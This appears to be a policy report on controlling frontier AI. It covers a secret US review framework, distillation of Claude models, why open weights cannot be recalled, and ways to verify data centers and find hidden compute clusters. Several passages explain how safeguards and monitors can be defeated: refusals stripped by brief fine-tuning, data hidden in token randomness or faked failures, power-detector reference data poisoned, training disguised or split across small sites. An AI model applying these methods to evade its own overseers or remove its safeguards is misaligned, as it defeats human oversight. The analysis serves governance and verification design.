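| GPT-5.6, limited at government request | Everyone except about 20 companies | 12 days until clearance | More time for testing |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, limited release | Everyone except vetted defenders | 13 days | Head start for defenders |

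The US government finished its framework for reviewing models in August but didn't publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry don't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The IAEA keeps operators' data confidential but publishes its rules, so operators know what to expect and outsiders can object if the agency treats two countries differently. Conner warns that under secret rules a president could favor one company, or even one political party, without anyone finding out.

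The framework also leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework therefore doesn't cover advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The Daily Signal's sources say officials may add open models later.

### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

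That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. To detect such copying, a company has to look for patterns across many accounts, so it also monitors honest customers. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the rivals' models gained from the copying. Anthropic was accusing its competitors, and all three have capable researchers who might have made similar progress anyway.

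Refusals offer some protection against copying, since a rival can't train a model on answers the original didn't give. But the rival can still copy general skill in reasoning or programming, and then decide what the new model should refuse. Staged release delays copying only until the rival gets access.

### Why nobody can recall an open release

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every user depended on its servers. If it had published the weights, each person who downloaded them would have had a complete working model. If 10,000 people download a model and the authorities persuade 99 percent of them to delete it, the remaining 100 copies still work as well as the original, and their owners can make as many more as they like.

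Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They can't repair the safeguards in copies people have downloaded, see what people do with them or cut anyone off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that removing a model's refusals can take a few dozen training examples and only minutes.

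For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist. The ban would be among the least intrusive controls, because a public release is visible to everyone, so nobody would have to enter a building to discover a violation. It also would not apply to less dangerous models. Somebody would still have to test each model for this level of skill before release, though the developer could run the test with an outside tester present.

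The ban would have to cover every developer able to train such a model, because one release anywhere would defeat it. As training costs fall, more developers will be able to do so each year, and eventually some will be too small or obscure for a government to know about. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that "nonproliferation is not a permanent solution to malicious use", and that its purpose is to give society time to prepare.

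American law may be another obstacle. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

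### The case for open weights

Open weights let outside researchers examine how a model works internally and repeat one another's tests years later. Researchers studying Fable 5, by contrast, lost access along with everyone else on June 12. Open weights also help competition, since a small company can build a product on a free model without depending on a larger rival.

Gomes is most persuasive about countries without their own AI developers. The paper cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and only 30 of those had regions offering AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 of these AI-capable regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Few other countries could train a frontier model, but many could download a smaller one and adapt it to their languages and laws.

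The June order strengthens this argument. Governments, hospitals and companies outside the United States lost access to Fable because of a decision they had no say in. The US government couldn't have taken away weights that users had already downloaded. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the question of who may use these models is quietly moving out of open politics.

Gomes also argues that restrictions may move risk elsewhere, because people who can't get a model openly will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or informal channels, where nobody supervises them. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But the survey shows only that employees get around workplace bans on widely available tools. If no developer anywhere has published an expert virology model, people can get one informally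 only if someone steals it. Gomes's argument is much stronger where only some countries restrict release, because people can then download a similar model from another country.

Restricting open weights may also miss part of the problem, because researchers have removed the refusals from closed models too, through paid fine-tuning services. This weakens the case for treating closed models as safe, but a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training examples, test the resulting model and withdraw it, which nobody can do for a copy on a private computer.

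Gomes proposes instead to distribute weights widely and build the safeguards into the hardware. Chips would record training runs and limit unverified work, and an international body similar to the IAEA would support the system. This would keep the benefits of openness, but it would probably be more intrusive than a ban on publishing a few dangerous models. The ban would affect only the few developers able to make such models, whereas the hardware checks would apply to anyone who owned a suitable chip. The checks would also not cover the millions of chips already in use.

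### Customers compared with nuclear operators

Companies that offer remote access to AI models collect information much as the IAEA does, but about very different people.

| | Nuclear operator under safeguards | Fairwind partner | Fable 5 user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number affected | Over 1,300 facilities and other locations | Over 650 organizations | Hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's account |
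| What they disclose | Plant layouts and material accounts | Details for a background check | Their requests, with data kept for 30 days |
| Site visits | About 11 days a year on average | None | None |
| Continuous monitoring | Cameras and seals at many plants | Logged use | Automated filters |
| Power to refuse | None; the IAEA reports to its board | Google can refuse access | Anthropic can block a request or an account |

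A Fairwind partner, much like a nuclear operator, is an organization with professional staff that knows the conditions in advance and accepts them to get something it wants. Unlike the operator, it doesn't have to accept site visits, so Fairwind is probably less intrusive than nuclear safeguards.

Remote access is less intrusive than safeguards for any one member of the public, but it affects far more people and exposes more personal information. The IAEA counts the plutonium in a reactor but does not monitor how people use the electricity, whereas a filter on a general AI model has to process whatever people type, which may include medical worries, business plans or a message to a former spouse. This screening is usually automated, but it is run by a company with commercial interests, while the IAEA's staff answer to many governments.

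Companies could reduce this intrusion by keeping only flagged requests and deleting the rest immediately. They would then have less evidence for investigating jailbreaks the filter missed, which is the reason Anthropic gave for keeping Fable data for 30 days. They could also require proof of identity only from people who want help with virology or hacking. Most customers would then stay anonymous, though the filter would still have to read their requests to identify the topic.

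## Checking declared data centers without exposing their secrets

An AI company can filter its customers' requests because it already has them, but an outside checker has no such access. No government would let a rival read its companies' training data and model weights just to confirm that those companies had kept a promise. But the checker only needs to answer a narrow question, such as whether a data center trained a prohibited model.

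Structured transparency aims to give the checker only the answer they need. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes an example from arms control, a machine called CIVET that measures the radiation from a nuclear warhead. The measurements would reveal a good deal about the warhead's design, so the machine shows inspectors only whether the object passed. Managed access similarly limits what inspectors see by putting a cover over a centrifuge.

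Most proposals for AI concern large operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for anyone who uses thousands of AI chips for months. The checker has to establish that the operator described its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, and that the operator did no other large-scale work. A cheater will target whichever check is easiest to evade, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

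### One check from start to finish

Suppose a data center declares that it only runs an approved model for customers. A check that combines the main proposals would go roughly like this:

1. The operator commits to a record. It logs the model, input, output and settings of every job, and keeps the log to itself. The checker receives only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the log. Changing one letter of the log would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the log.
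2. A trusted device confirms that the record is complete. Network taps on every cable to the outside world send the checker a hash of everything that passes, and the log has to account for all of this traffic. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever the taps send, so the operator can confirm that they sent hashes and nothing else.
3. The checker picks segments of the record at random. The operator has already committed to the hashes, so it can't rewrite the log to suit the choice.
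4. A jointly trusted facility re-runs those segments. The operator enters the original data, and the facility confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the outputs.
5. The facility reports pass or fail, then deletes the data.

The facility handles one side's secrets and has to convince the other side, so neither side alone can supply the computers. Cankaya would use at least three sets from different supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the checker and one by a third party. A verdict leaves the facility only if all the sets agree. Within each set, a fast AI chip that nobody needs to trust does the heavy calculation, and a much simpler device compares the results. The fast chip never receives the operator's claimed output, so it can produce a match only by doing the calculation.

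The re-run also has to reproduce the original exactly. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. According to Cankaya, the operator can solve this by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment.

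A failed check doesn't always mean cheating. An operator that can't produce data to match its own hash has failed outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Nuclear inspectors face the same uncertainty when a kilogram of plutonium is missing from the accounts. Both kinds of inspection need a procedure, agreed in advance, for finding the cause of a discrepancy.

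### How many segments to re-run

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the checker re-runs n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 re-runs catch the cheating about 95 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent are false, 300 re-runs catch it 26 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000. These odds don't depend on the data center's size, so a site with ten times as many chips needs no more re-runs to detect the same fraction of false segments.

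Re-running segments largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching cheaters and exposing the host. In the example based on their model, doubling the weapon's value raised the required detection rate from a third to 89 percent. If 1 percent of segments are false, the checker can meet the higher rate by increasing the number of re-runs from 40 to 220. All it learns from the additional re-runs is whether each of those 180 segments passed or failed.

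The fraction of a data center's computing that inspectors have to look for shrinks as training requires less compute. The table shows this for a data center with 200,000 chips whose operator logs a secret 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations as customer work, assuming the compute needed to reach the same capability falls sixfold each year.

| | Chips the secret run occupies | Share of the data center | Re-runs for 95 percent detection |
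|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | 14.5% | 20 |
| In one year | 4,800 | 2.4% | 125 |
| In two years | 800 | 0.4% | 750 |
| In four years | 22 | 0.011% | 27,000 |

Even the last figure amounts to only 270 re-runs a day. More re-runs require more computers in the facility but no more inspectors, so sampling can keep up with falling training costs much better than customs officers can. However, 22 chips would fit in a closet, and an operator hiding such a small run would have no reason to use an inspected data center.

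The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the checker must re-run about twice as many segments. A cheater could also leave the secret job out of the log, and the checker could then never pick it for a re-run. Only the taps or other sensors could reveal the omission.

### What could leak, and in which direction

Three hundred pass-or-fail results contain at most 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes. Suppose, though, that the checker's equipment has a flaw and lets out one kilobyte a day. Copying a one-terabyte model would take:

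10¹² bytes / 10³ bytes per day = 10⁹ days

At that rate, leaking the weights would take about 2.7 million years, so they are safe. The training methods are still at risk, because a valuable algorithm can fit in a few kilobytes, which would leak within a week. The operator would lose a commercial advantage, and the leak would help the technology spread.

Cankaya would accept practically no leakage to the checker and warns that even a few bits could matter. A malicious device could send one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because the verdict would then not appear and everyone would notice. The two sides would therefore agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

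The operator may want to smuggle data too, to get the results of a secret job past the taps. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate how much it could hide in ordinary traffic. An AI model's output is partly random, and current methods of re-running leave about a tenth of a bit unexplained in each token. By hiding data in those unexplained bits, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could send out 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running should close most of this gap.

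An operator that fakes hardware failures can choose where an answer breaks off, which gives it a much narrower channel of about 1,000 bits a day. Sending out a four-kilobyte algorithm this way would take about a month, but the result of a secret experiment comparing two training methods would fit in one bit. So taps might stop an operator from taking a secretly trained model out of the building, but they are much less likely to stop it from getting research results out.

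### Enclaves, chip features and taps

A secure enclave is a sealed environment on a chip. Both sides read a program in advance, the chip runs it on data that neither can see in full, and a secret key inside the chip signs the result. Leading AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have secure enclaves. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests in such enclaves in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

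An enclave adds almost no equipment to a site, but both governments have to trust the chip's designer and the factory that made it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates enclaves as still needing research before regulators could rely on them. Its main concern is scale, because frontier training uses thousands of AI chips at once. According to earlier work it cites, enclaves couldn't cover jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested adding that ability in its next generation.

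Designers could build more verification features into future chips, such as a log of everything the chip does. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin for error. A chip that inspects its own instructions can also refuse to carry them out, which could give the checker a power that the IAEA lacks. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such refusal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's compute, and that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

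Network taps work with chips that are already in place. Stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades, and Cankaya cites 60 such devices at Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt. A tap for verifying a treaty would need additional functions, such as overwriting parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message, and releasing packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't be used to send one. Cankaya and colleagues have tested this only in a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much, though other engineers have built devices with similar functions that reach that speed.

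A cruder measure would reveal even less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text of a model's answers but not the far larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and never need to see any code, but the operator would lose some freedom in how it uses its chips.

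### What a power reading can show

Every calculation uses electricity, so a checker could clamp a probe around a chip's power cable and look for signs of training. The chip also reports its own power use, but through software that the operator controls.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces from a single Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload. Their detector distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. The detector caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time without having seen that particular disguise before.

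The fourth disguise updates only a small part of the model and spends most of the time generating ordinary answers. The detector caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time. Researchers raised that to at least 98 percent by adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when the weights change. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even an undetected cheater would need more chip time.

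*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector trained to recognize declared work from the current a GPU draws and to flag anything different. Over a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The main weakness is that the operator runs the chip while the checker makes the recording from which the detector learns. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely, and no alarm showed that anything was wrong. A checker would have to supervise the recording closely and regularly test the detector with known training that resembles what a cheater might hide. Both studies also used just one chip, and Kimpson's model had only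 168 million weights, about 1/6,500 as many as Amazon's Ergo.

Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognizing what kind it was. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work could plausibly take anywhere from 8 to 12 megawatt-hours, an operator that does it with 8 can use the other 4 for secret work, and the meter will show 12, which is still within the expected range.

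*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this slack on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter couldn't rule out secret work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because secret work may use a faster format. One schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the tightest conditions, which included re-running the declared work, the upper limit on secret work fell to 0.059 times capacity. In a data center with 200,000 chips, that still leaves room for about 11,800 chips' worth of secret computing, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly eight months.

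Power readings can also give away secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that readings taken 1,000 times a second can carry data out of a chip even when its enclave is switched on. The probes in these tests took between 200,000 and 10 million readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector did nearly as well with 1/256 as many readings, still about 39,000 a second. A probe that can recognize training may therefore also leak secrets, so its readings should stay inside a closed system that sends out only an alarm.

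### Proofs that need no facility

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the jointly trusted facility. It lets an operator prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain output, without revealing the model's weights. The checker can verify the proof on its own computer.

Such a proof takes far more computing time to make than the work it checks. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself should take less than a second. Proving only a random sample of requests makes the load manageable, since 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the checker could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need only ten times as many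 chips, but that estimate extrapolates from much smaller models.

These proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so a proof doesn't yet reproduce a chip's output exactly. Most systems also require the operator to publish the model's architecture. And proving that declared work is genuine doesn't rule out undeclared work, so the data center would still need taps or sensors.

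| Tool | What both sides must trust | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | The chip's designer and factory | Low, if existing chips are secure enough | On the market, but doubtful against a hostile state | The result of an agreed program |
| New features built into chips | The same, and that nobody added anything else | A new generation of chips | Several years away | Whatever the feature reports |
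| Network taps | Optical parts that both can inspect | Cankaya's target is below 10 percent of the chips' cost | Designs and a simulation | Hashes, then pass or fail |
| Power monitoring | The probe and the reference recording | Probes and guards on site | Tests on single chips | The kind of work, and possibly much more |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software | 13 minutes of chip time for one small proof | Works for small models | Whether one statement is true |

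### Can existing chips be trusted?

Harack and colleagues are the most hopeful about existing hardware. They see potential for a rapid rollout to an important part of the world's AI compute because many leading chips already have enclaves. Their plan depends on joint inspection of all the hardware, continuous monitoring afterward and excellent security. It also needs a neutral data center for the re-runs, which both sides would build and guard.

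Cankaya prefers not to rely on any chip that both sides have to trust. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip just by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's design therefore uses redundant computers and optical parts. It also puts the re-run facility inside the operator's data center, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. But every data center then needs its own facility, and each facility is another place where something could leak.

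Baker and colleagues are closer to Cankaya on this point. They expect that attackers could break current enclaves and that some countries might have to replace insecure chips. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. American companies design most of the leading chips, so the Chinese army has good reason not to trust an enclave inside one. The same enclave would probably be good enough for a Malaysian cloud company to show Washington that it isn't training models for a banned customer, since the company is less likely than the Chinese army to have the means to break the enclave.

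### Months or years

Estimates of how long this would take differ widely. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. The most promising exception was a secure processor that fits alongside an existing chip and can compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install equipment outside the chip in as little as several months. They expect a complete system for regulating data centers to take a few years, and classify rules for data centers as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that governments could build from parts already on sale and deploy within weeks or months. Baker and colleagues give no date, but say cheaters will probably be able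 to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

These figures partly measure different things. A small team might build a demonstration tap in a few months, but equipping every large data center would take much longer, and convincing a hostile government that nobody can defeat the equipment would take longer still. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months is more a design requirement than a forecast. The same paper lists basic unsolved problems, including how to power the closed facility without creating a way for secrets to leak. Published tests have been limited to single chips and simulations, so a system that could withstand a determined state still looks several years away.

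Scher and Thiergart point out that governments needn't wait for missing technology, because more physical access can often substitute for it. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology. But these substitutes are more intrusive, so a regime that began soon would probably intrude more at first than the designs suggest, and would become less intrusive only if the technology worked.

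The methods have limits even when they work. Harack and colleagues note that a computer can check a rule only if somebody can express it as a test on data, and that their scheme alone can't verify computations that rely on outside tools such as the internet. AI agents now use such tools constantly. Taps that record incoming traffic would let a re-run use the same web pages, but couldn't show what a program on someone else's server had done.

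Baker and colleagues share Toner's doubt that a fixed capability can be contained indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to watch models near the frontier while others prepare defenses. Harack and colleagues designed their system on the pessimistic assumption that developers can train large models across many small data centers. If they can, the equipment has to go into small sites too.

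### Compared with an IAEA inspection

If the technology works, these checks could disclose less than nuclear safeguards do. The IAEA receives plant layouts, material accounts and ten-year plans. An AI inspectorate would learn where the declared chips are and how the network connects them, but it would receive only hashes and verdicts about what the chips had done.

Ordinary users would lose very little privacy, because a checker would re-run only a small sample of requests, while a company's own misuse filter scans all of them. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. If the checker re-ran 300 of those, any particular request would have about a one in 57 million chance of being picked, and only a machine in a closed room would process it.

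Monitoring would be much more continuous than the IAEA's, however. Cankaya assumes constant monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves the data center, the devices they touch, the taps' cables, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. The IAEA has roughly one camera for each location it checks. If every chip needed its own power probe, a data center with 29,000 chips would have about 20 times as many probes as the IAEA has cameras worldwide.

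Repairs would bring inspectors back often, because Harack and colleagues expect them to return when an operator replaces failed hardware. Using Meta's published figures on its own training, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected failures a day. If one in ten needed a new part, someone would have to watch about ten repairs a day. The IAEA spends an average of only 11 days a year at each location, so inspecting a large AI data center would be more like monitoring the missile factory at Votkinsk, which had resident inspectors.

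Many companies might accept that exchange, because they care more about protecting their secrets than about keeping equipment out of their buildings. An army might not, since even sensors that reveal nothing about its models could show when a data center was unusually busy. All this equipment would be in buildings the operator had chosen to declare.

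## Finding data centers that were not declared

The IAEA calls a state's declaration correct if everything it lists is as described, and complete if nothing is missing. Iraq's hidden weapons program showed how hard it is to check completeness, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) cites North Korea in the early 1990s as another case.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies the terms "completeness" and "correctness" to AI. Completeness means accounting for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means that those chips do only what their owner declared. Network taps, enclaves and re-runs test correctness. Inspectors who watch 100 declared data centers perfectly still learn nothing about an undeclared 101st. A government that planned to cheat would probably follow the rules at its declared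 sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of a regime do. Inspectors can monitor a known chip however low the threshold falls, and there will probably be only a few chip factories for some years. But as a dangerous capability needs fewer chips, the buildings that could hold those chips become smaller, more numerous and more ordinary.

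### Chips without a known address

A government can begin the search at the chip factories by subtracting the number of chips it has located from the number that companies have made, much as nuclear inspectors balance their accounts of plutonium.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe what public information shows about who owns AI chips and where they are. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these and leave about a million untraced, which would set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for large ones.

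Governments with access to the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC should do better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly search for each other's chips. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of them, and calculates that whoever hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

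That is fairly reassuring about a race for the frontier, but much less so about a fixed capability. One and a half percent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in ten days. The estimate also relies partly on customer records, which are least reliable for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000, more than twice the number left unfound in the scenario. Some of those smuggled chips are probably in large data centers that satellites would find anyway.

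A government that expects an agreement can also buy chips early and store them. Stored chips use no electricity and give off no heat, so inspectors can find them only through paperwork or from someone who knows about them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes that the parties locate and start tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day an agreement begins. If every new chip then went to a monitored site, a hidden stock could not grow.

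It could still become more useful as training methods improve. In two years, 800 chips could match today's 29,000, and they would fit in 100 servers.

### What satellites and power meters can find

A working cluster is harder to hide than a stockpile because it draws so much power. By Parshall's figures, an Nvidia H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 150 to 200 megawatts, at least as much as 125,000 American homes. At the same rate, a data center with 200,000 chips would need 300 to 400 megawatts.

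According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. At that size a data center needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A program they cite for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or hospital.

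The table applies these figures to a secret 100-day run on H100s. The run takes 10²⁶ operations today, and the compute needed is assumed to fall sixfold each year.

| | Chips | Power | Seen from a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | 47 MW | Probably stands out, unless disguised |
| In one year | 4,800 | 8 MW | Doubtful |
| In two years | 800 | 1.3 MW | Resembles a hotel or hospital |

An operator willing to wait could already get below the limit. Today's run needs about 4,000 chips and 6.5 megawatts if it is spread over two years instead of 100 days. Newer chips would further reduce the power needed, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year.

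These limits also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If an operator does try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The operator could build underground, or pump the heat into a lake or the sea.

Teague and colleagues examined the extreme case of a cluster on the seabed. Its heat would rarely be visible at the surface, but building it would be conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables, and they normally carry transponders that anyone can track. The cluster would also need constant repairs. Meta's training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, more likely. The best time to look for those is probably also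 during construction.

A cluster hidden inside a factory uses electricity around the clock, while most businesses close at night. Utilities already find hidden loads by tracking electricity use. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 H100s. The utility cut the theft by over 80 percent by comparing the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded there.

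Parshall's method depends on accurate electricity readings, which a government can get from its own grid. A rival government controls its own meters and could falsify the data, or it could build the cluster beside a power plant and bypass the public grid. Electricity monitoring is therefore much better for policing private companies at home than for checking on another state.

### Buyers, spies and staff

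A large secret site also leaves traces in trade and banking records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest checking whether a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centers need, and having banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. An evader can respond by buying through shell companies, as chip smugglers do, or by using older or domestically made chips.

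Intelligence agencies can look for all these signs and also use informants and intercepted messages. The IAEA has no spies and, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, relies on tips from national agencies and its own limited information to decide which suspect sites to investigate. Agencies can collect intelligence without the target's consent, but Baker and colleagues point out that this intelligence is harder for third parties to verify. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood it with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important.

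Some of the best human sources may be the people who work at the site. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) lists whistleblower protection among four ways to verify what AI developers do. Wasil and colleagues would also pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, as American securities law does. In one case, three people who reported the brokerage Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money were awarded a total of $83 million.

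The more people know about an undeclared data center, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each insider had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 95 percent with a staff of 300 and less than 10 percent with a staff of ten. The true chances are probably lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and could threaten their families.

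Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, in case a government stops staff from contacting inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors who can question staff and examine the hardware to taking off in a plane without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison suits a declared data center much better than a secret one, whose staff wouldn't be on any list of people to interview. Inspectors could still ask researchers at declared laboratories about colleagues who had left without explanation.

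### Four methods that each catch 40 percent

None of these methods is reliable alone. Wasil and colleagues hope that they will work together like slices of Swiss cheese, with the solid parts of one covering the holes in another. If each of four independent methods has a 40 percent chance of catching a secret site, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ ≈ 87%

Most of that gain comes from the assumption that the methods are independent. A data center in a tunnel under an air base, with its own generators and a staff of soldiers, could escape satellites, power meters, bank reports and whistleblowers alike. Suppose that a fraction b of secret sites is out of reach of all four methods, while each method still catches 40 percent of the total. Together they catch:

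(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − 0.4 / (1 − b))⁴]

If 25 percent of secret sites are in a blind spot shared by all four methods, the share of sites that the methods detect together falls from 87 to 71 percent. If 50 percent are in the blind spot, the share detected falls to 50 percent, and at 60 percent the four methods together detect no more sites than one would alone. These are averages over all secret sites, but a capable government would choose a site in the blind spot.

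False alarms reduce the figure further. Suppose there are 1,000 innocent sites that might look like a secret data center, and each method wrongly flags 5 percent of them. If a single flag justifies a visit, inspectors will visit about 185 innocent sites. If they require flags from two methods, they will visit only 14, but their chance of catching a secret site drops from 87 to 52 percent. The estimate of 14 is optimistic, since some innocent sites would trigger several methods at once. An aluminum smelter, for example, runs day and night, gives off a lot of heat and buys heavy electrical equipment.

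The speed of detection also matters. If inspectors have an 87 percent chance of finding the site within a year, and their daily chance of finding it stays constant until they do, they have a 43 percent chance of finding it during a 100-day training run. Spotting the construction would give them more time.

### Dividing the work among many buildings

An operator could also divide the training among many small sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so the sites don't need the very fast connections used within a single data center.

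Parshall estimates how many random inspections it would take to find at least one such site in the United States. The smallest has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts. Its steady load would stand out on its own meter, so Parshall assumes the operator hides each site behind the meter of a business using at least five times as much power. About 235,000 places qualify. A run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would take about 130 sites, and fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would find at least one of them with 95 percent probability. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year.

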